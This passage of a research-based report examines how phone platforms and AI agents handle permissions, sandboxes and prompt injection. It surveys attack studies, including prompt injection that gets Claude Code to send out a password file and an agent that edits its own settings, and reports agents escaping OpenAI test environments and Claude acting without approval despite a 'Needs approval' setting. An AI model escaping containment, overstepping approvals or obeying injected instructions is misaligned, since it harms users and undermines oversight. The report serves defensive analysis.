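Apple introduced its version, App Intents, with iOS 16 in 2022. Developers write a short piece of code for each action, giving the action's name and the information it needs. A bookkeeping app might declare "Add receipt", which takes an amount, a date and a photo. Siri and Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks, can then add a receipt without opening the app's screen. The app's own code does the work and can refuse an amount that makes no sense. If the developer hasn't declared an action for deleting the accounts, Siri can't call one, even if an attacker uses prompt injection to request it.

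Apple said in June 2024 that a new Siri would use these actions to carry out tasks across several apps, but in March 2025 it postponed that feature. During the delay, iPhones had many declared actions but no assistant that could combine them the way Apple had shown. The actions still worked in Shortcuts, so developers' effort wasn't wasted, but their use there is little evidence of how reliably an AI agent will choose the right one.

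Android's equivalent, AppFunctions, arrived with Android 16 in 2025. The developer marks a function in the app's code and describes what it does. Android keeps an index of these functions, and an assistant searches the index and calls the function it needs. The assistant must hold a special permission that ordinary apps can't get, so a malicious game can't get receipts from the bookkeeping app just by calling one of its functions. The restriction protects users and also gives Google and the phone makers a say in which assistants can use the system.

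In February 2026 Google showed Gemini, its assistant, finding pictures in Samsung's Gallery app through AppFunctions on the Galaxy S26. It also announced that Gemini could use apps that had declared no functions, by tapping and scrolling on their screens. Google first previewed this second method on a few phones in the United States and South Korea, with a limited set of apps, such as those for ordering food or a taxi. Gemini runs the app in a separate window on the phone, and the user can watch or take over.

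### Who asks before the agent acts

With App Intents, the app decides whether an action needs confirmation. When Siri calls "Pay invoice", the app's code can pause, ask iOS to show a summary, and continue only if the user agrees. The developer can also require the user to unlock the phone first. But if the developer didn't include a confirmation step, the action may run without asking the user.

When it first shipped, AppFunctions relied mainly on the assistant and the app to confirm actions with the user. Google says that when Gemini operates the screen, it alerts the user before completing a sensitive step such as a purchase.

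| | App Intents (iOS) | AppFunctions (Android) | Gemini operating the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the app's developer does | Declares each action | Declares each function | Nothing |
| What the agent can do in the app | The declared actions | The declared functions | Potentially anything the screen offers |
| Who asks for confirmation | The app, through iOS | The assistant or the app | The assistant |

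Declared actions make it easier to ask the user for a clear confirmation. The bookkeeping app receives the amount and the payee as values, so it can show the user that it is about to pay 400 euros to a particular company, and the payment will match what the user approved. An agent that operates the screen has to infer from the image that a button marked "Continue" will spend money. If the model misreads the screen, or a prompt injection causes it to treat the button as harmless, the agent may not ask for confirmation at all. Confirmations are much more reliable when code outside the model triggers them.

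Microsoft has not yet settled when agents on Windows must ask a person for confirmation. In its developer material, it says that human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow for sensitive actions", which leaves the choice to whoever builds the agent. According to Millward, an agent in a container can also explain that it lacks permission and ask the user or an administrator for help. That may be useful, but it gives a hijacked agent a chance to persuade the user to give it more permissions.

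### Apps that declare nothing

On an iPhone, other companies' agents can't use a bookkeeping app that hasn't declared any actions, because the sandbox prevents one app from tapping another's screen. They have to tell the user that they can't help. On Android, Gemini can operate the app through its screen instead, if Google supports that app. Gemini can then do things the developer would not have declared as actions, such as opening the page that closes the account.

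The safer method therefore requires more work from app developers than the riskier one, which requires none. Other companies' agents could get around missing declarations by using Android's accessibility functions, which let an app read and operate the screen. But Google Play's rules forbid most apps from using these functions to plan and carry out actions on their own. The rule has good security reasons behind it, as Muse's reading of Signal chats suggests, but it also leaves Google's own assistant with a method that its competitors in the store mostly can't use.

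Developers have mixed incentives to declare actions. A taxi app may get more bookings if assistants can order a ride, but an app funded by advertising loses ad views each time an agent gets an answer without showing the app's screen. Developers also have to maintain the actions and handle agents' mistakes. Neither Apple nor Google has set a deadline like the one that moved Android apps to runtime permissions. Such a rule would be hard to write because Google can't easily check whether a bank has declared enough of what its app can do, whereas it could check an app's target API level automatically.

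Apple and Google don't appear to have published a count of apps with declared actions. Such a count could overstate adoption, since an app that declares one action out of forty would count as converted. The companies also haven't said how often people refuse a confirmation, or how many of Gemini's tasks on Android go through the screen.

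## 2025 to 2026: evidence on permissions and containment for AI agents

Researchers can install coding agents and assistants that run on the user's own computer, attack them and record what they do, so the evidence about them is better than the evidence about agents on phones. Most of it dates from 2026, and much of it concerns assumptions that worked for apps but fail for agents.

### What changes when the program is an agent

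An app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's needs depend on what the user asks for. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, UC San Diego, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and other institutions, argues that an agent's permissions must therefore change with the task, and that the system must work them out from the user's words.

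Reading an agent's add-ons in advance doesn't solve this. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill, the usual kind of add-on for OpenClaw, mostly describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses the tools at run time. The same skill can lead to different tool calls if the request or the model changes.

An app takes its instructions from its developer, but an agent also takes instructions from what it reads, and often it should. A coding agent using an unfamiliar service needs to follow the steps in that service's manual. If it ignored every instruction in a document, it would resist prompt injection but be much less useful. Web browsers have a similar problem, since most pages contain code written by strangers, but a browser can identify which site a script came from and restrict it accordingly. A language model receives one stream of text, and it is hard to establish where each sentence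 in it came from.

Agents also act faster than people can review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Even a careful reader may not have enough information to decide, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, that information may not be in the action itself. For example, a request to upload a spreadsheet to a shared folder is fine unless the agent copied everyone's salaries into the spreadsheet ten steps earlier.

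### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system. They liken the language model to an untrusted user and the ordinary software around it to the kernel. They liken tools to system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the text the model works from to memory.

An operating system gives each process its own memory, but all four agents in the study put the output of every tool into one shared text. A web page fetched by one tool could therefore influence how the agent used the next tool. The code that controlled access to files ran with the same rights as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over the message code might get around the file controls.

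The researchers chose agents with different designs. OpenClaw has the most features. IronClaw is a security-focused alternative that runs many of its tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to check. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container that limits its access to files and network connections.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset before every attack. They mostly used the recommended settings. The attacks came from a malicious skill or from someone allowed to message the agent. A monitor in the Linux kernel recorded events such as a write to a protected file, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's report of what happened. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

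The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| What the attack tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
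| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes worked best. Three agents had a sandbox, and 13 of the 15 sandbox attacks against them failed. The other two succeeded because of small mistakes. All five attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default.

But a sandbox around the whole agent did little to separate what was inside it. NemoClaw protected the computer's credentials and program files, but every attack on the separation between users and skills worked. All four agents gave one user's secret to another user and, when an attacker told them to, sent messages to people outside the conversation.

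Pirch and colleagues single out IronClaw because only seven attacks succeeded against it. Seven also succeeded against Nanobot, although more of the attacks applied to it because IronClaw lacked some of the targeted features. But Nanobot's result depends on a sandbox that is off by default, which the researchers turned on because the project's documentation recommends it.

Some of these attacks matter more than others. An agent with only one user can't leak secrets between users. The study also counted an attack as successful if the agent opened any web address it received, which many owners would want it to do.

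The choice of model mattered too. The main tests used Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, and six of 12 worked on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model has a negligible effect on many of the attacks. That fits IronClaw's results but understates the improvement for OpenClaw. However, the researchers didn't rework the failed OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5, as a determined attacker would.

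### Five principles and eleven attacks

Pirch and colleagues tested agents that people run for themselves, while *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also covers commercial products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. It examines which of five established computer security principles each of eleven published attacks violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
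|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the rights its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the software and settings that restrict it | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request, whatever route it takes | 3 |
| Secure information flow | Private data can't reach the wrong place, even through permitted steps | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread a prompt or choose a bad setting | 2 |

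In one attack, a code file contained hidden instructions for Claude Code to read a file of passwords and send its contents to the attacker. Claude Code asked the user before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran a simple network test without asking, and the attacker could use that test to carry the data. The agent had access to more commands than it needed, and nothing stopped it from sending data from a private file to an unknown server.

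Tamper resistance failed in Amp, another coding agent, because Amp could edit its own settings file. An attacker could get it to add a command to the list of commands that ran without approval. In a third case, an attacker used a web page to plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the ChatGPT Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker.

The counts in the table are only a rough guide. For some attacks, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists more violations in its text than in its table. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace the Red is among the institutions behind the paper. The attacks are demonstrations against real products, not a sample of what criminals do, and a researcher who looks for ways to get data out will mostly find failures of information flow. No one built the proposed defences and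 ran the attacks again.

According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to make language models reliably separate instructions from data, and attackers who adapt keep getting past models trained to do so. Even perfect separation wouldn't be enough, because an agent that ignores any instructions in an invoice can still pay the wrong person if the invoice lists a false account number.

Another unsolved problem is how to turn a user's wishes into rules that software can enforce. "Don't share sensitive data" is clear enough to a person, but a program needs definitions of which files are sensitive and what counts as sharing. A second language model could write the rules or check each action, but an attacker might manipulate that model too, and nobody can specify its output in advance.

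A rule also has to apply at a level where the system can recognise the action. The kernel can block a network connection, but it can't distinguish a connection that pays an invoice from one that displays it. Declared actions such as "Pay invoice" would help the system make that distinction.

The paper also argues that a 2026 escape by AI agents doesn't show that capable models will escape any container. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. The environments shared a service that could make internet requests for them, and nobody had restricted those requests properly, so the paper considers the container incomplete.

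That is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it requires developers to find every indirect route before the agent does. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had worked around restrictions during tests and internal use.

### What the settings say, and what happens

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined how users set the rules that are enforced outside the model. They reviewed 21 research proposals and tested five commercial products in May and June 2026.

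Five of the proposals predict what the agent needs from the request or its context and don't let users set any rules. Six accept rules in ordinary language, such as "never email my customers". Five offer a fixed choice of always, once or never, as phones do. Three use labels that mark data as private or public, and three have users write structured rules or program code. One proposal is counted twice.

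Permissions based on predictions or ordinary language are easy for users, but usually rely on a language model to interpret them. Permissions written in code are precise, but few people can write them. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that were easy to use, had formally defined rules and enforced them without a language model, but none of the 21 systems met all three criteria. Only six clearly allowed users to change or withdraw a permission later.

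The commercial products did better on later changes, but their settings didn't always match what the agents did.

| Product | What users could set | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Access to chosen folders | An old session kept its access, and the app had no way to withdraw it |
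| ChatGPT (chat) | Approval for each restricted action | Users couldn't approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | It opened Gmail without the permission that the chat version required |
| Codex | Prompts, or automatic review by a model | Automatic review covered every tool in a session or none |

The first result is the most serious. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft and, according to the browser's log, marked the action as not needing approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm by itself, but a user who selects "Needs approval" has no reason to expect exceptions, and no setting turned them off.

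A user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reopened an old task and found that the agent still had permission to delete files, although users had been told that this permission would end with the task. Unlike that permission, Apple's Full Disk Access has always had a switch to turn it off.

None of the five products' code is public, so Michael and Roesner could observe only what the products did. The products also change often, so the findings describe them as they were in mid-2026. Still, the findings suggest that most of these companies gave users a choice between answering a great many prompts and leaving the decision to a model they couldn't fully control.

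### How often people approve

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to prompt the user for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved roughly 93 percent of these prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Android users had approved about 84 percent of permission requests in the two studies of phone permissions that measured the approval rate.

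Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox. On a Mac or Linux computer, the agent can read files and can write inside the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Within those limits it rarely has to ask for permission, and Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84 percent.

Many users had already found their own ways to avoid prompts.

| Behaviour of Claude Code users, mid-2026 | Share |
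|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved | 97% |
| Plans rejected when Claude presented one for approval | 39% |
| Users who had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had switched prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts off | 25% |

The same people who approved nearly every command when prompted rejected two plans in five. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms a developer can judge, so people may be better at reviewing plans than individual commands. But they may also reject a plan because they dislike its design, which is unrelated to security.

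Neither of Anthropic's best-known figures measures safety. A 97 percent approval rate would be right if 97 percent of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic concedes that most probably were. Anthropic doesn't report the number of prompts or the share of harmful commands that people approved. The rate also leaves out everything that happened in sessions without prompts. The 84 percent figure measures the drop in prompts, but not how many of the missing prompts would have led someone to stop a mistake, or how many attacks the sandbox blocked.

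Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, as habituation would predict.

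Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing by clicking "yes", so 13.6 percent may well be too low for a programmer whose own files are at risk. The drop during long sessions is harder to dismiss, although it would also appear if the testers were eager to finish. Auto mode still let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

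Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It reported serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. But it looked only at sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded them, so the percentages don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

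In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks were fixed beforehand and designed for an older Claude model. When that older model was tested separately without auto mode, attackers succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt but 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts in which they adapted their approach. The result against fixed attacks is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker who keeps trying.

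Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer auto mode, since it says developers at companies submit about 25 percent more code changes with it. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Research from outside the company supports the view that people struggle with these prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions go ahead without review, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, a user asked to approve running setup.py can't tell from the prompt what the code will do.

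Asking people to write their own permission rules in advance may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with actions that went beyond what the user's task required. Participants who wrote rules stopped fewer of these actions than people who only answered prompts. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. In 114 of their 140 rules, participants had postponed the decision by having the agent ask later. A rule that never allowed access to private data would have blocked every unwanted use of that data in the study without stopping any useful one.

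Some developers hope to reduce permission prompts by having the system learn from a user's past answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may approve the same request repeatedly because they are tired or have a deadline, so a system that learned from those approvals could make bad habits permanent.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that habituation was a core weakness of human approval. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. That would mean fewer prompts, but it would still require a way to identify those actions, and an attacker will try to make a harmful action look routine.

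### Following the data

Prompts and sandboxes both control single actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. Information-flow control also tracks where data came from and where it may go. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything made from that data inherits the label.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied this to agents in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees the contents of emails or files. The other extracts information from those contents but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the labels and checks the rules before each tool call.

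Suppose Anna tells her agent, "Send Ben the invoice he asked for in his last email." The planning model might write this:

```
email = last_email_from("Ben")
name  = extract(email, "Which invoice does Ben want?")
file  = find_file(name)
send(to="Ben", attachment=file)
```

An attacker has taken over Ben's mailbox and added a hidden passage to the email that tells the agent to send Anna's tax return to another address. In an ordinary agent, the model that reads this passage also decides what to do next. CaMeL makes its plan, which is to send one file to Ben, before anything reads the email, so the hidden passage can't add a step or change the recipient.

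But it can still do some damage. The reading model might be fooled into answering "tax return" when the program asks which invoice Ben wants. The program would then find the tax return and try to attach it, which is when the labels matter.

| File the program found | How the program chose it | Who may receive it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 114 | From a name in Ben's email | Anna and Ben | Sent |
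| Tax return | From a name in Ben's email | Anna | Blocked, or Anna has to confirm |

The check compares the recipient with the people who may see the file, and Ben may not see the tax return. It doesn't depend on anyone recognising the hidden passage as an attack. A sandbox that lets the agent read Anna's documents and send mail would have allowed both steps.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that includes prompt injections, compared with 84 percent for a system without the defence. The loss, about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do, is modest for a guarantee that holds however an attacker words the message, as long as the labels and rules are right and the software that enforces them works.

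These controls could cause more problems in real use. Some requests are hard to plan without reading the data first. If Anna says, "Do whatever Ben asks in his email," the planning model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email says. The system also needs labels that show who may see each file. An online document store may already record that Anna shares an invoice with Ben, but a folder on her PC usually doesn't. If every file in that folder is labeled "Anna only", the agent will have to go back to asking for her approval each time it sends one.

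Labels can also spread too far. When a model reads 50 messages and writes a summary, nobody can reliably tell which message influenced which sentence. To be safe, the system has to assume the summary contains something from all 50 and give it all their labels. Soon the labels block almost all data from being sent anywhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much each input contributed, for example by removing one message and checking whether the agent's action changes. These are research proposals, and none is ready for an operating system.

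Microsoft researchers, including Mark Russinovich, developed a related system called FIDES in 2025. Like CaMeL, it has its rules built into its design. A successor, Prudentia, gives users some control and plans tasks so that it needs fewer approvals. Michael and Roesner still judge that it burdens users too much by relying on them to decide when to override its rules.
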